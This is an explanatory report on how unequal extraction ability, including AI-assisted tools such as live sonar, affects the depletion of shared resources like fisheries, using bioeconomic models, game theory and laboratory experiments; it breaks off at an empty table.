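# AI capability gaps and the depletion of shared resources

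## What is a commons, and how can one user have an advantage over others?

A commons, which economists also call a common-pool resource, is a resource that many people can use, that is hard to fence off, and that has less left for others whenever someone takes from it. Fisheries, groundwater and shared pasture are the usual examples. Writers have tried for nearly two centuries to explain why users so often deplete these resources. Users differ in how much they can take, though the simplest explanations treat them as all alike, and artificial intelligence (AI) may widen the differences.

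Suppose five boats with the same equipment fish a lake for a living, and then one skipper buys a much better fish finder. The fish may now run out sooner. The stock may also stay about the same while part of the catch shifts from the other four boats to that one. Or the other four skippers may stop limiting their catch because they see no point in leaving fish for a rival. The question is which of these happens, and under what conditions, when AI makes one user better at harvesting a shared resource.

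Forward-facing sonar is roughly this kind of equipment, and it is already on sale. It shows an angler live images of the lure and the fish around the boat. According to ABC News' *Some anglers praise forward-facing sonar* (2026), a full set costs about $2,500, and surveys in Minnesota found that about 30% of anglers used it, while 63% on one lake did.

### The lake in numbers

The standard growth curve for a fish stock is dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K), where X is the stock, K is the most fish the lake can hold, and r is the rate at which a small stock grows when it has plenty of room. If K is 100 tonnes and r is 0.4 a year, a full lake adds nothing because there is no room left, and a lake with 10 tonnes adds only 3.6 tonnes a year because there are few fish to breed. Regrowth is highest at a stock of 50 tonnes, where it is 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 tonnes a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the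 most the boats can take every year without shrinking the stock. A stock that has fallen below 50 tonnes counts here as depleted.

The catch equation is C = qEX, where C is the year's catch, E is effort (here the total days on the water across all boats), X is the stock, and q is catchability, the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If q is 0.001, a boat takes a thousandth of the stock in a day, or 50 kilograms when the lake holds 50 tonnes. Five boats that each go out 40 days a year put in 200 boat-days and take 0.001 × 200 × 50 = 10 tonnes, or 2 tonnes each. Regrowth replaces exactly that amount, so the boats can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely.

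If one skipper goes out 60 days instead of 40, the stock settles over some years at the point where the catch equals regrowth. From the two equations, this is X = K(1 − qE/r), or 45 tonnes. The busier boat then lands 2.7 tonnes a year and each of the others 1.8. One skipper has gained 0.7 tonnes, the other four have lost 0.8 in total, and each of those four can see that he would land more by going out 60 days. This stays true however many have already switched. The last boat still going out 40 days lands 1.2 tonnes, and would land 1.5 by joining the rest. When all five have switched, the stock is 25 tonnes and each boat lands 1.5 tonnes in 60 days, where it used to land 2 in 40. (Fuel and wages would reduce the incentive to switch, though they would have to be quite high to remove it.) This is the commons dilemma, which arises because each user keeps all of what he takes and bears only part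 of the loss.

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), gave the dilemma its best-known form. Herdsmen share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the gain from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and the remedies he saw were state control or private ownership. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) acknowledged that his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He wrote that a managed commons might work or fail, depending on the details, but he still held that an unmanaged one was certain to end in ruin once people took more than it could bear.

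Many commons have managers, often the users themselves, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career documenting them. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable". They agree with Hardin about open access, where anyone may take and no rule limits how much, but they reject the idea that users cannot escape it without outside help. One of their cases is the grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. About three quarters of the pasture in the Russian part had degraded under state collectives, as had more than a third in the Chinese part, which had gone from collectives to household plots. In the Mongolian part, where herders kept their old group rights and seasonal moves, a tenth had degraded. The three countries differ in more than their property rules, so the comparison is a poor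 measure of those rules' effects, but it is evidence against the claim that only the state or a private owner can keep a pasture in good condition.

Two of their remarks apply to unequal users. They write that agreement is harder to reach when users have substantially diverse interests. They also write that when newcomers arrive who do not share the local rules, the old users may stop enforcing their own restraint and join the race to use up the resource. A neighbour with much better equipment is not a newcomer, but the others might react to him in the same way.

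### One better boat, or five

Suppose the new fish finder doubles a boat's catchability from 0.001 to 0.002. The effect depends on who has one and how many days everybody then fishes. The catches below are yearly catches after the stock has settled.

| Case | Stock (tonnes) | Boat with the finder | Each boat without | All five boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finders, 40 days each | 50 | – | 2.0 | 10 |
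| One finder, 40 days each | 40 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| One finder; the other four cut back to 30 days | 50 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| One finder; the other four go up to 60 days | 20 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Five finders, 40 days each | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Five finders, 20 days each | 50 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

An extraction advantage is the ability to take more than others for the same effort or cost, and a capability gap is a difference between users in that ability. There is a gap when one boat has a finder but not when all five do, yet the worst result in the table comes from a case with five finders. If all five boats double their catchability and keep to their 40 days, they take fish faster than even a sparse stock can replace them, and the stock falls toward zero. By comparison, a single finder reduces the stock by 10 tonnes. Inequality between users may therefore not be the cause of a depleted resource,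 since the strongest user may only have been the first to get what everyone had a few years later.

The table also separates three outcomes that are easy to confuse: the state of the stock, the restraint of the users, and the division of the catch. When one boat has a finder and all five fish the same number of days as before, nobody has broken any understanding about days on the water, yet the stock is lower and the boat with the finder takes a third of the catch. The other four each lose 0.4 tonnes through nothing they did. The Experimental Economics Center's *Technology Externalities* (2006) calls this a technology externality, meaning that one user's better technology reduces the harvest available to the rest. If the four cut back to 30 days, the stock recovers fully, but they bear the loss and the better-equipped boat gets the benefit. If they instead go up to 60 days, everybody loses.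 Even the finder's owner ends with 1.6 tonnes, down from 2.0 before he bought it, so his advantage is worth having only as long as the others hold back.

None of this shows that a real fish finder doubles anything. The Center for Limnology's *Want to catch more fish?* (2026) describes Wisconsin researchers' attempt to measure the effect on Nebish Lake in the summer of 2025. Two teams of two undergraduate technicians fished for smallmouth bass nearly every day from late May through August, one with forward-facing sonar and one without, and swapped equipment halfway through. They caught 1,722 bass in 512 hours. The teams caught about 2.5 fewer fish a day with the sonar than without it, though the fish were slightly larger. Based on position logs, this may be because the sonar users moved slowly, turned sharply, and went after individual fish in deep water, and were not fishing while they searched.

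Professional anglers caught more with live sonar at bass tournaments in 2025, according to Outdoor News' *The forward-facing sonar study anglers have been waiting for is finally here* (2026). The Maryland Department of Natural Resources studied 73 anglers at eight events, where they could use the sonar in only one of the day's three fishing periods. The reported effect is larger offshore. Salt Water Sportsman's *Are Sonar Advancements Helping Anglers Catch Too Many Fish?* reports that boats with omnidirectional sonar caught 84% more billfish than boats without it at one tournament over 2024 and 2025, but crews that can afford such a system probably differ from the rest in other ways too. The Maryland comparison is the better guide because the same people fished with and without the device. Together with the Nebish Lake results, it suggests that q depends on both the device and its user, and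 that a new tool may widen an existing gap in skill.

A higher catch rate does not necessarily deplete a lake. In Arkansas, where researchers checked 700 boats, anglers without live sonar caught crappie at half the rate of those with it, according to Outdoor Life's *Live Sonar Helped Arkansas Anglers Catch More—But Not Bigger—Crappie*. The anglers without sonar kept a larger share of their catch, so the two groups' take-home catches differed by only about three fish per trip, and just 16 boats had reached the legal limit. These anglers were fishing for sport, whereas five boats fishing for a living would keep everything they could sell. According to a Minnesota research plan on the website of the LCCMR, a state commission that recommends environmental projects for funding, the sonar's effect on fish depends on how many anglers use it (E), how far it raises their catch rates (q), and how quickly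 the species replaces itself (r).

### Four kinds of advantage

The better boat's only advantage so far has been a higher q, meaning that it catches more for each day of effort. A larger net or a stronger engine also raises q. AI supplies neither, but it can aim the equipment a boat already has. The students on Nebish Lake lost time because they had to look for fish on a screen. A program that watched the screen for them and told them where to cast might well have turned their loss into a gain.

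A user can also have lower costs than others. With ordinary equipment, a day's fishing on this lake yields one kilogram for every tonne of fish in it, so a skipper whose day costs the price of 30 kilograms has no reason to go out once the stock falls below 30 tonnes. A skipper whose day costs half as much keeps fishing until the stock falls to 15 tonnes. The cheaper boat may do the lake more harm even if it catches no more per day than its neighbours, because high costs protected the last fish. AI can provide this advantage wherever labour makes up much of the cost, especially where people use the resource through a computer. Ostrom and colleagues already counted the World Wide Web among common-pool resources in 1999. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, can draw on a shared web server or a shared computing budget at any hour without anyone at the keyboard.

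A third advantage is knowledge, both of the resource and of its other users. Knowing where the resource is and how much remains helps a user mostly by raising q. A user also gains from knowing what the others will do, such as which skipper is about to break the agreement or how much restraint the rest will accept. Current AI is best at prediction from large amounts of data, so knowledge is probably the advantage it supplies most readily. Knowledge is also the only kind of advantage that can help protect the lake. Ostrom and colleagues note that tracking devices and the internet let large groups monitor one another and coordinate, and they list reliable indicators of a resource's condition among the things that help users govern it. A stock estimate helps the five skippers agree on a limit if they all have it, but if only one has it, he can use it to reach the fish before the others.

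Timing can also give a user an advantage. A user who acts faster gets to the fish first, which matters most when there is a fixed total to divide. In the north Pacific halibut fishery, catch limits protected the stock for decades, but the boats raced one another for shares of the limit, which led to waste, danger to the crews and poorer fish. A user who acts last can benefit from knowing what the others did. If the skippers report their catches every evening and one decides his own catch only after reading the reports, he knows exactly how much the others have left in the water. Software can do both, reacting within a fraction of a second or waiting until everyone else has committed.

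### Two meanings of "faster"

People who worry about AI and shared resources often say that AI will make a commons collapse faster. This can mean that the resource runs out in fewer seasons, or in fewer rounds of a laboratory game. It can also mean that users sooner reach cooperation collapse, the point at which they stop keeping to an agreed or sustainable share.

On the lake, rapid depletion and the breakdown of restraint can each happen without the other. If all five boats have finders that triple their catchability and every skipper keeps to the agreed 40 days, the stock halves, from 50 tonnes to 25, in about two years. If the finders only double catchability but every skipper breaks the agreement and goes out 60 days, the stock falls along exactly the same path, because q × E is 0.6 in both cases. Yearly stock figures alone would therefore not show whether the skippers had kept the agreement.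 If only one boat has a finder and its owner's neighbours go up to 60 days in protest, restraint ends in the first season, but the stock still takes nearly fourteen years to halve.

In his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin describes the spoiling of a commons in two stages. One selfish user gains a "competitive advantage" over the restrained users, whom he calls angels, and then some of the angels notice that they are losing out and try to get their share before others do. The advantage he had in mind was a lack of scruple rather than better equipment. The second stage may happen either way, since a skipper who sees his catch drop from 2 tonnes to 1.6 has no easy way of knowing whether his neighbour fished more days than agreed or bought new sonar. Ostrom and colleagues describe many resource users as people who will cooperate only if assured that free-riders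 will not exploit them, and such people could stop cooperating in either case. It is just as possible that they would tolerate a neighbour's better equipment more readily than cheating.

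## What does theory predict when one user can take more than the rest?

The skippers in the first table fished a fixed number of days whether or not it was profitable. Economists usually assume that the number of days depends on profit, which considerably changes the predicted effect of a better boat.

### Boats enter until fishing stops paying

Anyone can now launch a boat on the same lake, which has room for 100 tonnes of fish and a growth rate r of 0.4 a year. If we count effort in blocks of ten boat-days, an ordinary boat's catchability q is 0.01 per block. A tonne of fish sells for a price p of 1. A block costs c = 0.5, which covers fuel, upkeep and the wage the crew could have earned ashore. When the stock is X tonnes, a block lands qX tonnes and earns a profit of pqX − c. Profit is zero when the stock is c/(pq) = 0.5/0.01 = 50 tonnes.

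If the lake holds 60 tonnes of fish, a block of 10 boat-days brings in 0.6 and costs 0.5, so somebody goes out more often or launches another boat, and the stock falls. If it holds 40, a block loses money, some skippers stop, and the stock recovers. The stock settles at 50 tonnes, where 20 blocks a year land the 10 tonnes that grow back. That catch is worth 10 and costs 10 to land.

A single owner of the lake would stop much sooner. With 10 blocks a year the stock would be 75 tonnes and the catch 7.5, at a cost of 5, so the owner would clear 2.5 a year. Economists call this surplus rent. Under open access the boats compete it away, because skippers have no reason to pass up a profit. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflects the fact that "the natural resources of the sea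 yield no economic rent". But zero profit need not mean a depleted stock. At these prices the stock happens to settle exactly at its most productive level, and the waste is the hundred boat-days that a sole owner would have saved.

If every boat's catchability doubles to 0.02, the break-even stock halves to 25 tonnes, the yearly catch falls from 10 to 7.5, and the boats again earn nothing. Where fishing starts out expensive, the first improvements do raise the catch. If a block had cost 0.8, the stock would have settled at 80 tonnes and yielded 6.4 a year, and doubling catchability would have lowered the stock to 40 tonnes and raised the yield to 9.6. The catch grows until the break-even stock falls to 50 tonnes, then shrinks. Once costs are included, five boats with fish finders no longer empty the lake, because catching the last 25 tonnes would cost more than the fish are worth.

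### One boat with twice the catchability

If only one boat has q = 0.02, its owner breaks even at 25 tonnes and everybody else still breaks even at 50. The owner can therefore fish the lake down to just below 50 tonnes and hold it there, and the others will leave because they lose money by fishing.

He would prefer a larger stock. If he had the lake to himself and counted next year's profit as fully as this year's (no discounting), he would do best at 62.5 tonnes, halfway between his own break-even level and a full lake. But ordinary boats make money at any stock above 50 tonnes and would start fishing, so he gives up the larger stock to keep the lake to himself.

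| Case | Stock (tonnes) | Boat-days a year | Yearly catch | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, ordinary boats | 50 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| Open access, every boat with double q | 25 | 150 | 7.5 | 0 |
| One boat with double q, keeping the others out | 50 | 100 | 10 | 5.0, all to that boat |
| One boat with double q, no possible rivals | 62.5 | 75 | 9.4 | 5.6, all to that boat |

So a capability gap can leave twice as many fish in the lake as general adoption of the same device, and give one user the whole catch. The strong skipper doesn't cause the difference, because his rivals' costs keep the stock at 50 tonnes, as they did before he bought the device. If his boat could fish only 40 days a year, he would land 4 tonnes and the ordinary boats would land the other 6. If an AI tool began on one boat and later spread to all of them, the stock would first be 50 tonnes and the first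 owner would make a profit of 5. Once every boat had the tool, the stock would fall to 25 tonnes and nobody would make a profit.

The mathematician Colin Clark got the same result in 1980 for a game among a limited number of boats, each choosing its effort based on the current stock. As Hannesson (1997) describes it in *Fishing as a Supergame*, the low-cost boats undercut the high-cost ones by fishing the stock down to a level that keeps them out. Hannesson adds that if fish grow back between seasons, the strong user has to leave few enough that the stock is still unprofitable for the others when the next season opens. On this lake that means leaving about 40 tonnes each autumn, which grow back to 50. A boat that is only 10% better than the rest cannot profitably fish the stock that low, so the others come back every year for part of the regrowth. A boat needs an advantage of about 25% to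 shut them out.

Exclusion protects the stock only if the strong skipper is patient enough. At 50 tonnes, permanently leaving one more tonne in the water costs him 0.5 in profit today. It also makes his annual catch of 10 tonnes slightly easier to land, which saves him about 0.1 a year, a return of 20% (regrowth hardly changes near the top of the growth curve). A skipper who wants a higher return, because he has debts or expects to lose the lake, will fish the stock below 50 tonnes. If he wants 40%, he will hold it at about 42 tonnes. A skipper who cares only about this season will fish it down to 25 tonnes, the level general adoption would have produced.

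A larger advantage gives a boat owner less reason to hold back. When fish are cheap to catch at any stock, leaving more of them in the lake to make fishing easier saves little money, so for a boat with ten times the ordinary q the return on that extra tonne is only about 2% a year. At an interest rate of 5%, its owner would hold the lake at about 47 tonnes, still far more than the 5 tonnes that would remain if every boat had ten times the ordinary q.

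The other weak point is the assumption that rivals can leave. In Gordon's model a skipper who gives up loses nothing, since the cost c already includes what he could earn ashore. But a skipper with a paid-off boat and no other work may count only his fuel. If fuel costs what 20 kilograms of fish sell for, he will keep going out until the stock is down to 20 tonnes. If the strong skipper counts his own time, he breaks even at 25 tonnes and cannot drive these rivals out. If he too counts only fuel, he can, but only by holding the stock at 20 tonnes himself. Either way, the lake ends up with fewer fish than it would under general adoption among skippers who have other work available.

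He could also pay the others to stay ashore, which would be efficient because his boat lands fish at half their cost. But he earns 5.0 a year by undercutting them and would earn 5.6 with the lake to himself, so he would offer them at most 0.6 a year in total. Under open access, anyone else with a boat could also turn up and ask for a share.

### How much patience an agreement needs

Hannesson points out that Clark's result need not hold when the same users meet year after year, because they can agree on a catch and respond to cheating by retaliating the next year. Suppose that after one breach everyone permanently returns to fishing for himself. For one user, let c (not cost here) be the yearly payoff while everyone keeps the agreement, d the payoff in the year he defects, and p (not price here) the yearly payoff during the punishment. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be his patience, meaning how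 much a payoff next year counts relative to the same payoff now.

Keeping the agreement is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), the user keeps the agreement if c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, which gives

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

If four equal users each have d = 6, c = 3 and p = 1, restraint holds when δ is at least 3/5 = 0.60. Now suppose one of them gets equipment that would let him take 12 in the year he defects. If his share stays the same, he needs a δ of at least 9/11, or about 0.82. The other three still need only 0.60, but the agreement holds only if he also meets his higher threshold.

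The obvious remedy is to give the strong user a larger share. The four users earn 12 a year together, and the division that requires the least patience leaves them all equally tempted to break the agreement. If the strong user gets s and each of the others gets w, then (12 − s)/11 must equal (6 − w)/5, with s + 3w = 12. This gives the strong user about 4.4 and each of the others about 2.5, and everyone then needs δ of at least 0.69. The group can therefore preserve both the resource and the agreement, but the three weaker users give up about a sixth of their income, and the agreement remains more fragile than it was among equals.

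Hannesson notes that the punishment only has to last long enough to cancel the gain from a breach. If everyone's patience is 0.8, three years of retaliation will deter any of four equal users. Even permanent retaliation fails to deter the strong user at his old share, but four years are enough under the unequal division. Slow detection makes every user harder to deter. If a breach goes unnoticed for two years rather than one, the four equal users need a patience of 0.77 instead of 0.60.

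This calculation probably understates how much patience the strong user needs to keep to the agreement, because it assumes he ends up as badly off as his neighbours once the agreement collapses. On the lake, he was the only user who did well without an agreement. If his punishment payoff is 2 instead of 1, he needs a patience of 0.90 to accept the old share and 0.72 to accept the best division. If it is 4, he earns more without the agreement than from his old share of 3, so no amount of patience will keep him in at that share.

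Hannesson applies the same condition to a model fishery and asks how many users can sustain the best joint policy by threats alone. If the stock grows by at most 20% a year and fish are cheap to catch while abundant, two users can do so at a discount rate of about 11%, three at about 5%, and fifteen at about 1%. Cheating is more tempting when there are more users because the cheat keeps the whole gain from one season's overfishing but bears only his share of the later loss. When Hannesson lowers one user's costs, even modestly, the number falls to not much more than two, whatever the discount rate or the productivity of the stock. This happens even though he sets the joint policy to suit the low-cost user, which should make cheating least tempting for that user. The drop is steepest in fisheries where high costs had let many users cooperate, because the collapse of the agreement would cost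 each of them little.

Side agreements about shares are hard to reach in practice. The economists Johnson and Libecap studied the Texas shrimp fishery in 1982. According to the summary by Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996) in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, they argued that tailoring a quota to each fisher required too much information and side payments were impossible to administer, so the only feasible limit was the same for everybody. Each fisher gains the same amount from such a limit, but the better ones give up more, so some of them would lose overall and oppose it. In the numbers above, a uniform quota corresponds to leaving the strong user at his old share, where he needs a patience of 0.82.

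### Would a user with a large enough stake conserve alone?

The economist Mancur Olson came close to the opposite conclusion in 1965. He argued that a collective good is most likely to come about in a small group of very unequal members, because a member who receives a large enough share of the benefit gains by providing the good even if he pays the entire cost. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his theory, Olson (2008) calls the typical result in small groups the "exploitation of the great by the small".

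The argument works well for upkeep. Suppose a hatchery costs 1 a year and adds 3 tonnes to the lake's yearly growth. Five skippers with equal shares of the catch would each get 0.6 tonnes, so none would pay for it alone. A skipper who takes half the catch would get 1.5 tonnes and would pay for it, and the other four would get 0.375 tonnes each without paying. Catching costs would shrink all these gains a little. Even the strong skipper who has driven everyone else off the lake would build the hatchery, because he would catch all the extra fish himself.

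Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan treat leaving fish in the water as equivalent to contributing to a public good, and in their model it is. On a lake with free entry, however, the strong skipper will pay for a hatchery but still refuse to let the stock rise above 50, because he catches the fish the hatchery adds, while anyone can catch the fish he leaves.

Their own model shows when the larger user does conserve. Two fishers share a stock for two seasons. Whatever they leave in the first season grows, and in the second they catch everything, each in proportion to his fishing capacity. Suppose the stock is 10 tonnes, any fish left in the first season triple, and the two boats together can take 30 tonnes in a season. A fisher who leaves a tonne in the first season gets back three tonnes times his share of the total capacity, so he loses by waiting if his share is less than a third. The table gives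 the catches over both seasons as the boats' capacities become less equal.

| Smaller boat's share of capacity | What happens in season one | Smaller boat's catch | Larger boat's catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both wait, if each trusts the other | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 30% | Both fish flat out | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | The smaller fishes, the larger waits | 8.4 | 9.6 | 18 |
| 7% | The smaller fishes, the larger waits | 3.6 | 22.4 | 26 |

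The effect of inequality is U-shaped. A little inequality does no harm, but with more, the smaller fisher loses his reason to wait and the larger one joins the race. When inequality is large enough, the smaller fisher can do so little damage that the larger one conserves regardless. Olson is right about this last case, though even there the smaller fisher raids the stock in the first season. Two equal fishers who distrust each other will also race, and end with 10 tonnes between them. At 20%, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the larger fisher does better by waiting even when he knows the smaller one will not.

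Olson's result holds only if nobody else can take much of what the large user leaves. A strong fish finder does not guarantee that. Hannesson tests how sensitive the result is to this condition, using a different model in which one country controls most of the area where a stock lives and an unlimited number of outsiders fish the rest down to their break-even level every season. Breeding depends on what everybody leaves. If the dominant country controls the whole area, it keeps the stock at its best level. If it controls 95%, it leaves a stock a quarter smaller, and the fishery's total profit falls by a third. The outsiders, with 5% of the area, collect about 19% of the remaining profit. If the dominant country controls half the area, it leaves barely more fish than open access would.

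Even a large user who would gain by providing a shared good alone has little leverage over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that when a subgroup benefits from providing a good by itself, its members cannot punish free riders by withdrawing, since withdrawal would hurt them too. On a commons, the user with the large stake is therefore both harmless and easy to exploit, because he gains from conserving the resource even if the others do not. The strong user in the patience calculation is dangerous because he has so much to gain by defecting.

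Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also let fishers earn a living outside the fishery. In general this makes conservation less likely, because a fisher with other prospects loses less if the stock collapses. On Gordon's lake, the ordinary skippers' other prospects kept the stock at 50. The results differ because leaving the lake takes an unprofitable boat off the water, while the prospect of leaving the two-season fishery tempts a fisher to fish out the stock first.

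### When the users differ in something other than strength

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries fishing the same stock. Each decides how much to catch based on the number of fish left, taking the other's behaviour into account. Neither reacts to what the other did in the past, so the model has no agreements or retaliation. Each extra fish a country eats benefits it less than the one before, and catching fish costs nothing.

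The model has an exact solution. Suppose that a stock s left after fishing grows to √s by the next year, so an unfished stock settles at 1, and that both countries have a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Acting together, they would leave 45% of the stock each year, and it would settle at 0.45. Acting separately, each takes about 35% of the stock, so they leave 29% and it settles at 0.29. The total catch is then about a sixth smaller than if they acted together. The stock stays above zero because each country still expects to eat some of what it leaves.

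Giving one country better boats would change nothing in this model, since both can already take as much as they like. Differences in patience do matter. If one country's patience is 0.6 and the other's is still 0.9, the impatient one takes about 51% of the stock each year, nearly twice the patient one's 27%, and the stock settles at 0.22. *A Great Fish War Model with Asymmetric Players* (2010) extends the analysis to groups of countries that form coalitions, and finds that unequal patience significantly affects how the resource is shared and whether coalitions benefit their members. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) returns to the original model and lets strategies depend on history, which makes threats possible again. It gives conditions under which the countries can reach an outcome that no alternative would improve on for both.

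Two recent models have users who differ in restraint. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) combines one responsible population with any number of greedy ones. The responsible population's government rewards low consumption enough to sustain the resource if nobody else uses it. The leader of each greedy population chooses how much to extract, knowing that extracting more shrinks the resource. If the greedy populations together extract faster than the responsible one can restore, the resource falls to zero. When the other greedy populations already extract that much, no single leader can save the resource by cutting back, so complete depletion is always a possible equilibrium.

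There is also exactly one equilibrium in which all the greedy leaders choose the same positive rate and the resource survives. Whether it still survives as greedy populations multiply depends on the responsible government's policy. When the resource is nearly gone, a member of the responsible population who conserves among other conservers must do better than one who does not. The resource then stays above zero however many greedy populations arrive; otherwise, it shrinks toward zero as their number grows.

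A resource can count as "sustained" here even when little of it is left. In the numerical examples, it settles at about 28% of its maximum under a generous policy and about 9% under a weaker one. Both count as depletion in this report, because regrowth in this model is fastest at half the maximum. Under the generous policy, every member of the responsible population ends up conserving, but even a single greedy population extracts everything that this restraint restores. The greedy populations are all equally strong, and Vahmian and Paarporn leave differences between them to future work.

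Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, model a fishery with so many fishers that no single one affects the stock. A selfish fisher takes everyone else's effort as given, so he sees no harm in his own. A cooperative fisher chooses his effort as though everyone else's would change with it. The stock starts at 70% of capacity. It falls below 30%, the paper's danger sign, when everyone is selfish and stays near 50% when everyone cooperates.

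They then compare two ways of mixing cooperative and selfish motives. If every fisher gives his own effect on the stock a weight of 30%, the stock stays above the danger line. If half of the fishers are fully cooperative and half are fully selfish, the stock falls below it. The selfish half fish harder because the cooperators hold back, and the cooperators respond by holding back further, which is the free riding that Olson described. When 70% of the fishers cooperate, the selfish minority still increase their effort, but the stock stays above 30%.

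In this model, all fishers have the same catchability, and no one's catch is large enough to change what the others find. That suits a coast with thousands of similar boats, but it cannot represent the single skipper who can keep a lake's fish stock at 50 tonnes by himself.

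## How do people behave when some can take more than others?

Nearly all of these models assume that users care only about their own takings. In laboratory games played for money, people usually take less than a purely self-interested user would, so a group can often preserve much of a shared resource even without rules. This restraint depends partly on the players having equal power.

### A last mover who can take everything

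In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) had 70 groups of four students play one round for real money. In the basic commons game, a group shares a pool worth $120. Each player may remove up to $30 from the pool but receives only $1 for every $3 removed, and the four split whatever remains equally. Removing $3 therefore earns a player $1 and reduces his share of the pool by 75 cents, a net gain of 25 cents, while each of the other three loses 75 cents. Everyone earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if everyone takes the maximum.

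In the basic game, all four players choose at once. In two variants, one player chooses last, after seeing what the others have left. This player is either a "boss", who may take up to $30 like everyone else, or a "king", who may take everything still in the pool. Each commons game also has a matching version in which players start with $10 each and decide how much to pay into a fund that triples the money and splits it equally. In that version, the king may take what the others have paid in. The two versions offer the same possible earnings, so taking $30 from the pool is equivalent to paying nothing into the fund.

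The table gives average choices in three of the six games and the earnings those choices produce under the payoff rules. A group could earn between $40 and $120.

| Game | Each of the three who went first | Last player | Each first player earned | Last player earned | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund, with a boss | Added $16.44 | Added $10.62 | $19.50 | $21.40 | $80 |
| Fund, with a king | Added $15.84 | Took out $0.63 | $16.40 | $21.90 | $71 |
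| Pool, with a king | Left $13.41 of his $30 | Took $48.16 | $11.00 | $21.60 | $55 |

Kings who shared a pool did the most damage and gained little from it. The three players before them left about $70 in the pool, so a king who took the ordinary maximum of $30 would have earned about $20. The average king took $18 more than that maximum, which earned him another $1.50 and cost the other three players a total of $13.60. The last player earned between $21 and $22 in all three games, but the amount the others had left varied.

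Groups with a king earned significantly less from the pool than groups with a boss or groups in the basic game. Some of the loss came from the weaker players, who took more than players in the basic game when they knew a king would follow them (p = 0.02). A boss made no detectable difference in the commons game (p = 0.71), so his advantages of timing and knowledge seem to matter much less if he cannot also take more. However, a boss did lower earnings in the fund version (p = 0.05). With only eight groups with a boss and nine in the basic game, a moderate effect in the commons game could easily have gone undetected.

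Kings treated the pool much worse than the fund, even though the players before them had behaved about the same in both. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity. A player who pays into the fund has done the king a favour, but a player who leaves $13 of his $30 in the pool has, from the king's point of view, already taken $17. If that is right, strong users may be less considerate when drawing on a commons than when drawing on other people's contributions, even where the sums are identical. The data support the theory only weakly, because it also implies that a king should take less after the others have shown more restraint, and the last players' choices had no significant relation to how much the others had left. The gap between the two king games itself is probably not a fluke, since the experimenters doubled the number of groups in both after the first results looked striking.

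A single round gives the weaker players no chance to respond. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, let groups play again and again, with one player who had both better information and the power to take what others had provided or left. Unequal power still lowered the group's earnings, most of all in the taking game, where the players who went first earned less than the one who went last. Players also put in or left more when others did, so one person's grabbing may well spread. (Researchers have since given the boss and king games to AI agents too.)

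### When some users have a higher limit

Few real users can empty a resource in one go. Usually everyone has a limit, and some limits are higher than others. Milam and Monaco (2026) studied this case in *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games*. They put 64 students into groups of eight for 20 rounds per treatment. Players could invest each of their tokens privately for a sure 5 points, or in a common fund worth 23X − 0.25X² points when the group put in a total of X tokens. Each investor got a share of the fund in proportion to their tokens. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the fund, but selfish players would put in 64, or 8 each.

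In some rounds all eight players had 10 tokens, in some all had 25, and in some four had 10 and four had 25. In theory these limits should not matter, since the predicted 8 tokens per player is within even the lower one. But groups put in about 56 tokens when all limits were low, 67 when they were mixed and 69 when all were high. Raising the limit for half the group increased the total almost as much as raising it for everybody, and the difference between those two cases was not statistically significant.

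Inequality mostly changed who did the taking. In mixed groups, high-limit players, who had 25 tokens, invested 11 on average, and low-limit players, who had 10, invested 5.7. The same people had invested 8.7 when everyone had 25 tokens, so a high limit alone does not explain the higher investment. Given what everyone else invested, low-limit players would have earned the most by investing about 5.5 tokens, close to what they did invest. High-limit players would have earned the most with about 8, so they were the ones overinvesting, and low-limit players accommodated them by investing less. High-limit players earned 139 points a round, just under the 141 that theory predicts for them, while low-limit players earned 57 instead of the predicted 66.

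Milam and Monaco suggest that the high-limit players may have felt entitled to more, or may have cared more about staying ahead of the others than about their own score. Their results fit both explanations. Either motive would be a problem for models like Hannesson's, in which a strong user keeps to an agreement if it pays him well enough. A user who wants to stay ahead, for example, has a reason to overfish even when it earns him nothing.

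### Who should cut back?

*Taxation, observability and cooperation in a social dilemma with heterogeneous populations* (Brent, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which players with a higher limit on what they may take can earn more. Groups of four share a pool of 60 units, which the experimenters refill in each of 18 periods. Two players may take up to 20 units a period and two may take up to 10. Players in a sense earn these limits, because the half who do better at a code-writing task get the higher one. A player who takes x units earns 8.9x − 0.2x² points, minus one point for every unit that anyone in the group takes.

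Selfish players take as much as they can, so the pool is empty at the end of every period. The group does best if nobody takes more than about 12 units. The weaker players cannot take that much anyway, so only the strong have to cut back. Other ways of reducing the total from 60 units to 44 look at least as fair on paper. The following table compares the options using the experiment's payoff formula.

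| Arrangement | A strong player takes | A weak player takes | Strong player's points | Weak player's points | Group's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
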